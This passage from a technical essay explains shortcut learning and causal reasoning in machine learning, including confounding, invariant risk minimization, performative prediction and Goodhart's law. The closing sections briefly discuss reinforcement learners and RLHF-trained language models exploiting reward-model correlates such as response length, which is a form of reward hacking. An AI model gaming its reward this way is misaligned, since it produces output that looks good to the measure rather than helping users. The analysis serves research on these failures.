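The last factor describes the doctors' policy, and the prediction changes whenever the policy does. If doctors treated half of each group, 12.5% of patients with asthma would die, compared with 6.25% of those without it. If doctors continue to treat 10% of patients without asthma, asthma appears protective only while they treat more than about 72% of patients who have it.

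We can remove this dependence by having the model predict the patient's risk of death *under a stated treatment*. Without intensive treatment, the risk is 20% for patients with asthma and 10% for other patients. With intensive treatment, it is 5% and 2.5%. Asthma doubles the risk in both cases. Patients with asthma also gain more from intensive treatment, which lowers their risk by 15 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for other patients.

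Deleting asthma from the inputs would not achieve this. If 10% of patients have asthma and the model has no other information about them, it would predict a risk of about 9% for everyone, which is less than half of an untreated asthmatic's risk. If other inputs reveal asthma, such as an inhaler prescription, the model could learn the same misleading pattern from them.

The conditional requirement that works for chest drains would be wrong here. Suppose half of the patients have asthma and a model correctly predicts each patient's risk without treatment. Among survivors, its average prediction is 19% for treated patients and 11% for untreated ones, because most of the treated patients have asthma. Penalizing this difference would make the model underestimate asthmatics' risk.

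To predict the outcome under a stated treatment from ordinary records, we can use back-door adjustment within each group of similar patients. Let S be other recorded variables that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looked on arrival. Then

P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(Y = 1 | x, T = t, S = s) × P(S = s | x).

If the model's inputs already include everything relevant, we don't need S and the right side is simply P(Y = 1 | x, T = t). The formula rests on several assumptions:

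- Among patients with the same x and s, no hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome.
- Some patients with each combination of x and s received treatment t.
- The treatment doesn't affect x or S, so we have to measure them before it begins.
- "Treatment t" means the same thing in the records as it will when doctors use the prediction.

The no-hidden-variable assumption is usually the hardest to defend, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the data. Suppose that 40% of asthmatics arrive with severe pneumonia and would have a 38% risk of dying without treatment. The other 60% have mild pneumonia and an 8% risk. The average is still 20%. But doctors now treat 97.5% of the severe cases and 85% of the mild ones, so only a tenth of the untreated asthmatics are severe cases. Their death rate is 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 8% = 11%, and a model trained without severity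 would give this as the risk without treatment. If the data include severity, the formula gives the correct risk, 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8% = 20%.

The correct estimate may be imprecise. Among 1,000 asthmatics, only 10 would be untreated severe cases, so the estimate of their 38% risk would come from just 10 people. The standard error of the 20% figure would be about 6 percentage points.

If doctors treated every asthmatic, the records would contain no direct evidence about untreated asthmatics, and overlap would fail. We could still estimate asthmatics' risk without treatment by assuming that treatment reduces risk by the same proportion for everyone. In the original example, treated asthmatics have a 5% risk, and treatment cuts other patients' risk to a quarter, so the estimate would be 4 × 5% = 20%. This is correct because the example has that assumption built in. With real patients, we couldn't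 tell from the data whether asthmatics respond to treatment in the same way as everyone else.

The treatment may also be poorly defined. "Intensive treatment" might include early antibiotics, a ventilator and closer monitoring, in a mix that varies between hospitals. A risk predicted under one hospital's version may be wrong for another's, even if both record the treatment under the same name.

All of this requires a record of what care each patient received, which the real pneumonia dataset lacked. Doctors who knew how the hospital treated asthmatics could correct the model's risk for asthma by hand, but they could not work out the size of the correction from the data alone.

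## How can a shortcut be found when nobody has labelled it?

The penalties in the last section need a record of the shortcut variable, and the method in *Causally-motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) also depends on extra labels. But a radiologist had to look through the CXR14 test images to find the ones that showed a chest drain, and developers can't label a shortcut they haven't thought of. Without labels, they can look for correlations that change between environments, or edit the inputs and see which edits change the predictions.

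### Comparing environments

Invariant causal prediction tests whether a set of variables has the same relationship with the target in every environment. It needs a list of meaningful variables, which the pixels of an image don't provide. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky developed in 2019 with Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, applies a similar idea to features that the model learns.

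We can split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimize

Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that, in each environment separately, no other final predictor would do better with the same features. If drains indicate disease more reliably at one hospital than at another, no single way of using them is best at both, which gives the model a reason to drop them.

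This condition is hard to impose on a neural network, so in practice developers add a penalty instead. If f is the whole model, they minimize

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a number that multiplies every prediction. The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the error in that environment.

IRM assumes that the features developers want have the same relationship with the target in every training environment, and that the shortcuts don't. Arjovsky looks for assumptions that are roughly true in real problems and strong enough to improve generalization. Whether this one meets both criteria depends on what differs between the environments, as the numerical lung example shows. In that example, Y is disease severity, L is how bad the lungs look and T is how much treatment is visible.

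Suppose one training hospital matches the original example and another differs from it in one respect. The table gives the best linear rule that satisfies IRM's condition and that rule's mean squared error at the original hospital before and after treatment is randomized there.

| How the other hospital differs | Rule that IRM selects | Original data | Treatment randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.4L + 0.2T | 0.40 | 0.64 |
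| It assigns treatment at random | L/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A worse scanner doubles the variance of the noise in L | T/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Severity has a variance of 9 instead of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the hospitals have different treatment policies, IRM finds the same rule as reweighting did, although nobody recorded any treatment. It only needs a record of which hospital each X-ray came from.

When they have different scanners, IRM makes things worse. A rule aL + bT meets the condition at a hospital if its covariance with Y equals its own variance. At the original hospital, this means

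a + b = 2a² + 2ab + 3b².

The worse scanner changes 2a² to 3a², and both equations can hold only if a = 0. IRM therefore ignores the lungs and uses the visible treatment, because the hospitals have the same treatment policy but different scanners. If treatment then changes, this rule does worse than always guessing zero.

If severity varies more at one hospital than at another, only a constant prediction meets the condition. L and T are effects of the disease, so the best way to use them depends on how much severity varies. A moderate penalty would allow some compromise, but IRM is clearly poorly suited to diseases that vary between hospitals.

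The most important limit for mediated shortcuts is that a mediator looks stable if its mechanism is the same in every training environment. If a hundred hospitals follow the same treatment guideline and are otherwise alike, IRM will still select 0.4L + 0.2T. The problem appears only when someone uses the model where the guideline doesn't apply, such as on patients no doctor has treated yet.

IRM is also less conservative than invariant causal prediction. In the earlier chain example, invariant causal prediction reported only A as a cause of B, but IRM would select the riskier rule (A + C)/2, because that rule also passed the test and has half the error.

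### Editing the input

An edit can test a change that never occurred in the training data, but somebody has to suggest what to edit. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both steps for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second of two sentences. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
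2. The system keeps patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning that matters for the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.

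Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if these edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label, by at least about 3 percentage points on average.

They tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The search selected ten patterns, including the already known negation and shared-word patterns. BERT exploited nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, exploited six. Neither model exploited the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. A pattern can therefore correlate strongly with a label in the training data without a model exploiting it.

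On two sets of reviews, 13 patterns had enough examples for the edit test, and BERT exploited none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "wonderful" correlate with positive reviews by expressing the sentiment the task measures. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they probably replaced one positive word with another. The result suggests that BERT didn't depend on particular words, but doesn't show that it ignored positive words in general.

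The edits are also imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can change more than the intended pattern, and when a text contains several patterns, the system removes them together. The measured effect may therefore be larger than the effect of any single pattern. The method can't find shortcuts that don't fit into a short true-or-false test, such as topic or style.

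Even so, the patterns can replace some human labels. On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, six of the ten patterns the system found involved words for demographic groups, although nobody had set the system up to look for them. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the patterns to balance the data and retrained BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as the 70% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups.

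Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, looked for shortcuts in programs that distinguish human speech from synthetic speech. They first compared eleven acoustic measurements between real and fake recordings. The stretches without speech separated the two well in a 2019 dataset, but hardly at all in the test recordings of a newer dataset, whose creators had trimmed those stretches.

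They then added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake test recordings. This shouldn't remove the traces that speech synthesis leaves in the voice, but it raised one model's detection cost, a weighted measure of its errors, from 0.004 to about 0.26. For a model trained partly on recordings with the silence trimmed, this measure rose from 0.203 to about 0.30.

Rubio and colleagues emphasize the relative increases in cost, which were more than sixtyfold for the first model and about 50% for the one trained on trimmed recordings. But the model trained on trimmed recordings had a much higher absolute cost before the edit and a slightly higher one after it. The contrast is clearer when both real and fake recordings get the extra silence. The cost of the model trained on trimmed recordings then falls slightly, to about 0.18, while the first model's cost still rises to about 0.26. So the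 first model did rely on silence, but removing that reliance made performance on unedited recordings much worse.

Adding more training recordings with the same bias didn't solve the problem. Rubio and colleagues found that extra silence in the fakes still raised the cost from 0.006 to about 0.10.

A fall in accuracy after an edit is good evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the intended evidence intact. When the researchers removed all sound below 2 kHz from real and fake recordings, every model did much worse, but the researchers attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence of synthesis.

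With natural data, we don't know how much a model relies on a feature, so it is hard to check whether an edit measures this correctly. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) therefore planted their own shortcuts. Their method, which tests programs that identify types of ship, divides a ship into six parts, three in the hull and three in the superstructure above it, and replaces them with the corresponding parts of another ship in all 64 possible combinations.

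Swapping parts can leave visible seams, which might change a prediction by themselves. As a control, Mohammad and Younis also swapped parts between ships of the same type. They defined a part's influence as the probability that swapping it changes whether the classifier is right. On the natural images, subtracting the effect of the same-type swaps reduced the average influence from 0.18 to 0.06, so two thirds of the apparent influence came from seams and ordinary variation within a type.

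To plant a shortcut, they grafted hulls onto ships so that the hull correlated at 0.9 with the label in the training data, while the superstructure was the true cue. After ordinary training, swapping the planted hull changed 52% to 59% of predictions, depending on the hulls they used. After they retrained the last layer on data in which hull and label were balanced, swapping the hull changed 9% to 15%. Across 45 combinations of shortcut, training method and random seed, accuracy on the worst group tended to be lower when swapping changed more predictions (a correlation of −0.94).

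They also planted color shortcuts of different strengths in pictures of cars. Changing the color altered 82% of predictions when the shortcut was strong, 30% when medium and 5% when weak. This is convincing evidence that such edits can rank models by how much they rely on a feature, at least when the feature is easy to isolate. The part-swapping method needs objects with a few standard parts in a standard arrangement, so it wouldn't work for most photographs of animals or people.

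### Why the feature correlates with the target

Like the background swaps described earlier, these edits can show that a model uses a feature, but not why the feature correlates with the target. Adding a drain to an image would have the same effect on a model whether drains correlated with the disease because doctors use them to treat it, because a hospital that sees more of the disease also uses more drains for unrelated reasons, or because an archive selected images by both disease and drain.

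The spoofing study shows how easily the causal interpretation can vary. Rubio and colleagues draw a graph in which the source of the speech, a human voice or a computer program, causes both the label and the silence in the recording, so they call the shortcut confounded. But a recording is fake because it comes from a computer program, so the source and the label are almost the same variable. If we merge them, the graph becomes fake speech → silence → recording, and the silence is a mediator. Adding silence to the test recordings would give the same results under both graphs.

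The test also doesn't show whether the model *should* use the feature. On the natural task with 26 types of ship, Mohammad and Younis found that the hull accounted for 46% of the classifier's sensitivity to swaps. When they gave a ship the hull of another type, the classifier still followed the superstructure 73% of the time and the hull 5% of the time. They don't claim that the hull is a shortcut, because hulls may distinguish some types of ship.

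Erasing a displaced windpipe from an X-ray might change a prediction as much as erasing a drain. It makes sense to use edits to find out what a model relies on, and then use medical knowledge and comparisons between hospitals to judge whether that feature's relationship to the diagnosis will last.

### Treating only the known shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose the severity of a disease, Y, affects how the lungs look, L, and the use of two visible treatments, a drain, D, and a breathing tube, E. Each of L, D and E equals Y plus its own noise, and Y and the noise terms all have variance 1. The best rule for predicting Y is (L + D + E)/4, with a mean squared error of 0.25.

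If developers know about the drain and remove its influence by reweighting, the model learns (L + E)/3, which gives more weight to the breathing tube. The errors after different changes in treatment are:

| What somebody randomizes | (L + D + E)/4 | (L + E)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Drains | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Breathing tubes | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Addressing only the known shortcut helps if drains change and helps slightly if both treatments change, but it makes the model less reliable if only breathing tubes change.

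In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) found this kind of shift in language models. They built six tasks with two shortcuts each and used three debiasing methods to make BERT ignore one of them. They measured reliance by how often BERT's predictions agreed with a shortcut, so 50% means no reliance.

In a task about synonyms and antonyms, reweighting reduced agreement with the known shortcut from 90% to 49%, but agreement with the hidden one rose from 75% to almost 100%. Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut stayed at about 67%. A developer who tested only for the known shortcut would have thought the method had worked.

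The effect of debiasing on reliance on the hidden shortcut depended on the method, although Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" increased it. Reliance rose in all six tasks with reweighting and with product of experts, which trains the model in combination with another that uses the known shortcut. With confidence regularization, which makes the model less certain about biased examples, it rose in three tasks and fell in three. Debiasing couldn't make BERT learn the intended solution to the commonsense task, which remained too hard for it even when the data contained only one shortcut and the methods removed it.

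These were small, mostly artificial tasks, and real datasets may contain many more than two shortcuts. Mohammad and Younis provide a newer example with natural images. They swapped backgrounds during training to make a ship classifier ignore the background, and the hull's share of the classifier's sensitivity rose by 7 percentage points. They also tried five other methods that don't use labels for the shortcut, including one that randomized hulls during training. None detectably reduced the hull's share, though the tests could have missed a reduction of less than about 4 percentage points.

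Another approach is to discourage the model from using any feature that experts haven't approved. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied this for models that combine known causes of the target, unknown causes and shortcuts. The simplest versions don't penalize the known causes, but the method penalizes both the unknown causes and the shortcuts because it can't distinguish them. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the penalized features' weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

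To see what can go wrong, let C be a known cause and U₁ and U₂ unknown causes, all independent with variance 1. The target is Y = C + U₁ + U₂, and in the training data the shortcut S equals U₁ + U₂. Giving U₁ and U₂ a weight of 1 each adds 2 to the L1 penalty, while giving S a weight of 1 adds 1. A weak L1 penalty therefore produces the rule C + S, which puts no weight on either unknown cause. A weak L2 penalty spreads the weight across U₁, U₂ and S, and produces C + U₁/3 + U₂/3 + 2S/3.

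Suppose S later becomes random, with the same variance as before. The error is then 4 for the L1 rule and 1.78 for the L2 rule. The correct rule, C + U₁ + U₂, still has no error. Using C alone would give an error of 2, so the L1 penalty led to a larger error than ignoring everything unfamiliar would have.

Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation where the shortcut correlated with the unknown causes. L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, and L2 divided it between the shortcut and the unknown causes. Both penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut correlated only with known causes, because the model could get the same information from those causes without a penalty. They failed in neural networks even in this case.

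They claim in their theory that an L2 penalty can't increase the weight on a shortcut, but in their own simulation L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The example above shows how this can happen. If S contains a tiny amount of noise, ordinary training gives it a weight of zero, but a small L2 penalty can raise that weight to nearly 2/3. This is possible because the penalty shrinks the weights as a group, which still allows individual weights to grow.

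A stronger penalty eventually removes the shortcut, but it can also suppress real causes. Hong and colleagues modified the MNLI training data so that every contradiction contained a negation word, then trained models on it. The penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on this shortcut also made the models' predictions worse.

One method, causal effect regularization, did better in the simulations. It penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the target. But Hong and colleagues set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the other features, which amounts to labelling the shortcut. The method would also be a poor choice for detecting collapsed lungs, because neither a chest drain nor the look of the lungs in an image causes the disease, and accurate estimates would lead it to penalize both.

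### Mediators that can help

Recording a variable on the causal path that the model should use may be easier than listing every shortcut it should avoid. *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* (Zapzalka and Makar, 2026) uses mediators that lie on a causal path between input features and the target. Its mediator bottleneck model predicts the mediators from the input, then predicts the target from the mediators.

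This can require two large models for each prediction. Zapzalka and Makar therefore propose an alternative, TIPMI, in which a teacher model learns using the recorded mediators and then trains a student model that doesn't need them. They report that both methods beat several others on one language dataset and two image datasets, without anyone having to identify the shortcut.

For an example with numbers, suppose we want to predict how many readers will find a product review helpful. The quality of the writing, A, affects how clear an editor judges the review to be, B, and clarity affects the number of helpful votes, C. Product type, G, also affects the votes and how positive the review is, S:

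- B = A + noise
- C = B + G + noise
- S = G + noise

A, G and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model given A and S but not G learns the rule A + S/2, with an error of 2.5. If positivity stops depending on product type but keeps the same variance, the error rises to 3.5.

Positivity carries no information about clarity, so the bottleneck model predicts clarity from the writing alone. It then predicts the votes from clarity, and the combined rule is A. Its error is 3 whatever happens to positivity. This method requires a record of clarity for the training reviews, but it doesn't require anyone to identify positivity as the shortcut.

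The method would work less well if positivity also correlated with clarity, because the model could then use positivity to predict the mediator. If the writing affected votes in ways that the editor's judgment of clarity missed, the bottleneck would discard that information.

Using clarity in this way is consistent with treating a chest drain as a shortcut. Clarity lies between the intended feature and the target, and predicting it keeps the model on the path developers want, whereas the drain is on a path from the target to the input that depends on hospital policy.

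But a mediator can be unsafe to use even though it lies between the input and the target. In the earlier pneumonia example, where asthmatics made up 10% of patients, a bottleneck model would predict treatment from asthma and then death from treatment. It would predict a 4.4% risk of death for asthmatics and 9.5% for other patients, compared with observed rates of 6.5% and 9.25%. The bottleneck would make asthma look even more protective, because asthma could affect the predictions only through the way doctors treated patients.

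## What happens when acting on a prediction is itself the intervention?

In most of the examples so far, a correlation stopped holding because somebody changed a guideline, a scanner or a background for reasons unrelated to the predictor. But people usually build predictors to act on them, and their actions can change the mechanisms that produced the training data. For example, if a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatics home, it would have taken away the intensive care that was probably keeping them alive.

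### Accurate predictions that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that uses a tumor's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. In the center's records, everyone received radiotherapy, and patients with fast-growing tumors died sooner. The center decides to treat only patients with slow-growing tumors, assuming the side effects are easier to justify for people who will live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who benefit from it.

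Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumors and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumors, but survival for those with slow-growing tumors is 60% with or without it.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
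| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones. Both shares were 60% under the old policy, and they rise to 75% and 67% under the new one. The model now ranks patients better because its use widened the gap in survival between the groups. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

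Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy. They prove that a model is self-fulfilling whenever doctors use it to treat only patients with good predicted outcomes and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome. In simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

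A useful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose half of patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the others have a 10% risk. Doctors use the model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk to 15%. The share of patients who have a heart attack falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance even though its use was preventing heart attacks.

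Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad therefore depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good predicted outcomes | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with bad predicted outcomes | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
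| Patients with bad predicted outcomes | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

This table assumes that there are only two groups of patients and that the old policy treated everyone the same. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups must come from a change in that group. Real policies are rarely this simple. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial.

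Calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual ones, at least shows that something has changed. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% now survive. The heart attack model is also miscalibrated, even though its patients' risk has fallen, because it still predicts a 30% risk when the actual risk is now 15%. In the same simple setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect on outcomes.

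The best test of whether a model helps is to give it to randomly selected doctors or clinics and compare their patients' outcomes with everyone else's. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend models that predict outcomes under a stated treatment.

Removing shortcuts from the training data would not have helped here. Everyone in the old records received radiotherapy, so the correlation between tumor growth and survival didn't come from differences in treatment. Fast growth does shorten lives, so it was a valid predictor. Deploying the model created a new path, growth → prediction → treatment → survival, on which the prediction is a mediator.

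Acting on predictions can also prevent us from collecting the evidence that would correct them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model's predictions to withhold ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If stem-cell transplant patients fall below that cutoff, withholding ECMO may lower their survival further. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't notice, because none of them receive it.

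This can happen even when the prediction doesn't alter the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the second kind, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. The prediction was correct, but the death doesn't confirm it, because the patient would have died after the withdrawal even if the prediction had been wrong.

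### Retraining until nothing changes

Retraining the radiotherapy model on data from after its deployment improves its calibration but doesn't help patients. The retrained model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumors and 20% for fast-growing ones. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to the same treatment decisions as before, so retraining the model again would change nothing.

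Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process in general. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ). If ℓ is the loss, a measure of error, then the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

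PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_S).
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, when we judge each model on the data that its own use produces.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that data produced by using a stable predictor can't show that the predictor is suboptimal. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable in this sense, which shows that a model's stability is poor evidence that it is good for patients.

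Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. We can put numbers on this with a formula from their paper. Let X be 1 for the riskier half of applicants and −1 for the others. The model predicts a default risk of ½ + θX, while the actual risk is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The last term is the effect of the prediction.

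| Model | θ | Predicted risk if X = 1 | Actual risk if X = 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data without the feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Repeatedly retraining the first model gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and θ soon settles at the stable value of 0.25. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between applicants. This lowers its prediction error because its predictions make risky applicants more likely to default and safe ones less likely, so both groups become easier to predict. The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's prediction error, and the riskier applicants would be better off with either of the other models.

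The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but the model itself causes 5 of the 75 percentage points. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. That is a serious gap if we want to know whether the bank should use a model at all.

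Retraining doesn't always lead to stable predictions. Suppose doctors give the heart drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model predicts 30% for the high-risk group, so they get the drug and their risk falls to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, so doctors stop giving them the drug, their risk returns to 30%, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues describe an abstract example with the same structure.

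They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Roughly, a small change in the model must produce only a small change in people's reactions. A treatment threshold violates this condition. Under further assumptions, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal.

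### Gaming and improvement

The people a model evaluates can also act on its predictions. Suppose a company uses a model to predict the quality of its employees' work, and that the causal graph is

lessons → skill → quality of work → customer ratings.

Let each variable equal the one before it plus independent noise, and let the number of lessons and all the noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction of quality from lessons and ratings is then ⅓ × lessons + ⅔ × rating. Employees who want a better prediction could respond in several ways:

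| What employees do | Change in prediction | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade friends to raise their ratings by 3 points | +2 | 0 |
| Take 3 more lessons and learn from them as before | +3 | +3 |
| Take 3 more lessons but learn nothing | +1 | 0 |

Inflating the ratings doesn't change quality, because ratings are an effect of quality. Taking lessons improves quality only if the lessons still produce skill, the mediator between lessons and quality. Fake ratings would not affect a company's prediction of quality if it used lessons alone, but that prediction would rise by the full 3 points when employees attended lessons without learning anything.

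This is a causal form of Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish three interventions that can break the relationship between a goal and a metric:

- **Setting the metric.** A teacher changes students' test scores, which doesn't affect what they have learned.
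- **Setting a variable between the goal and the metric.** If good work puts customers in a good mood and the mood raises ratings, the company could give every customer a free gift. Ratings may rise while quality stays the same.
- **Setting a common cause of both.** A teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, which improves their scores on two different tests. The scores rise on both, but one score may now reveal less about the other.

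The last case shows that a metric can become less informative even when the intervention achieves its goal. A metric can also stay informative when the intervention fails. If every employee inflated their ratings by exactly 3 points, the company could still rank them as accurately as before. The ranking gets worse when some employees inflate their ratings more than others.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use similar reasoning to distinguish gaming from improvement. Their example is a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy encourages applicants to improve. If better engineers simply contribute more, applicants who contribute in order to get the job are gaming the system. In symbols, the improvement that a classifier f encourages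 is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement, and otherwise they call it gaming.

Miller, Milli and Hardt show that a company doesn't always have to use only causes of the target to prevent gaming. Suppose practice improves skill, and skilled people contribute more code. The company scores applicants only on their code, which is an effect of skill. If adding p units of practice and c units of code takes ½(p² + c²) units of effort, an applicant's best response is to add one unit of code and no practice. But practice may make code easier to write, so that the effort is ½(1.25p² − pc + c²). The best response is then to add 1.25 units of code and 0.5 units of practice, so skill rises by 0.5 even though the company doesn't measure practice.

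Telling gaming from improvement requires knowing the causal graph and how hard it is for people to change each feature. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that a general procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causal graphs, so treating the problem as a question of incentives does not avoid the causal problem. They cite evidence that rewarding punctuality may not be a good way to raise productivity, even though it sounds like one.

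People's responses to a decision rule can also help identify which features affect the outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who uses them for this purpose. If a company starts rewarding open-source contributions and the new hires contribute more but are no more skilled, this is evidence that contributions don't cause skill. The evidence is weaker if the new rule also changes who applies.

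Some studies assume that all adaptation is gaming. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants change features such as their number of credit lines without changing their chance of repaying. That assumption is reasonable for someone who opens an account just to improve a score, but it would be wrong for someone who pays off a debt, which could improve both the score and their ability to repay.

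A reinforcement learning program, which learns to choose actions that earn rewards, can also learn to act on a correlate of its goal as if it were a cause. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a simple example. An off-policy method, which can learn from actions that a different rule chose, learned to influence a variable that correlates with its goal but doesn't reliably cause it. An on-policy method, which learns from the results of its own current rule, avoided the error.

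### Why do raters prefer longer answers?

Developers of language models deliberately optimize against a predictor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. The usual formula is

P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. If one response has a reward 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

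Reward models often favor responses that are long, use certain formatting or agree with the user. Whether this is a problem depends on why those features correlate with people's preferences. For length, there are at least four possibilities:

| Why longer responses win | If the language model writes longer responses, does quality rise? | Do raters like them more? |
|---|---|---|
| Informative content makes a response both longer and better | No | No |
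| Being correct takes more words, for example to show every step | No | No |
| Extra words add useful information | Only while they are informative | Only while they are informative |
| Raters like length itself | No | Yes |

In the first row, content is a confounder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this possibility to illustrate causal Goodhart, and suggests that optimizing for length would then produce longer answers that are no better. Whether that happens depends on how length is optimized. Suppose the content's informativeness has a variance of 1, and length and quality each equal informativeness plus independent noise of variance 1. A response that happens to be 2 units longer than average has an expected quality 1 unit above average, but adding 2 units of padding to an existing response doesn't change its quality. Selecting longer responses from those a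 model already writes can therefore improve quality even when training the model to write longer ones doesn't.

In the second row, length is an effect of quality, while in the third it affects quality through a mediator, the information in the response. Training can break that path by making responses longer without making them more informative, just as employees can attend lessons without learning anything.

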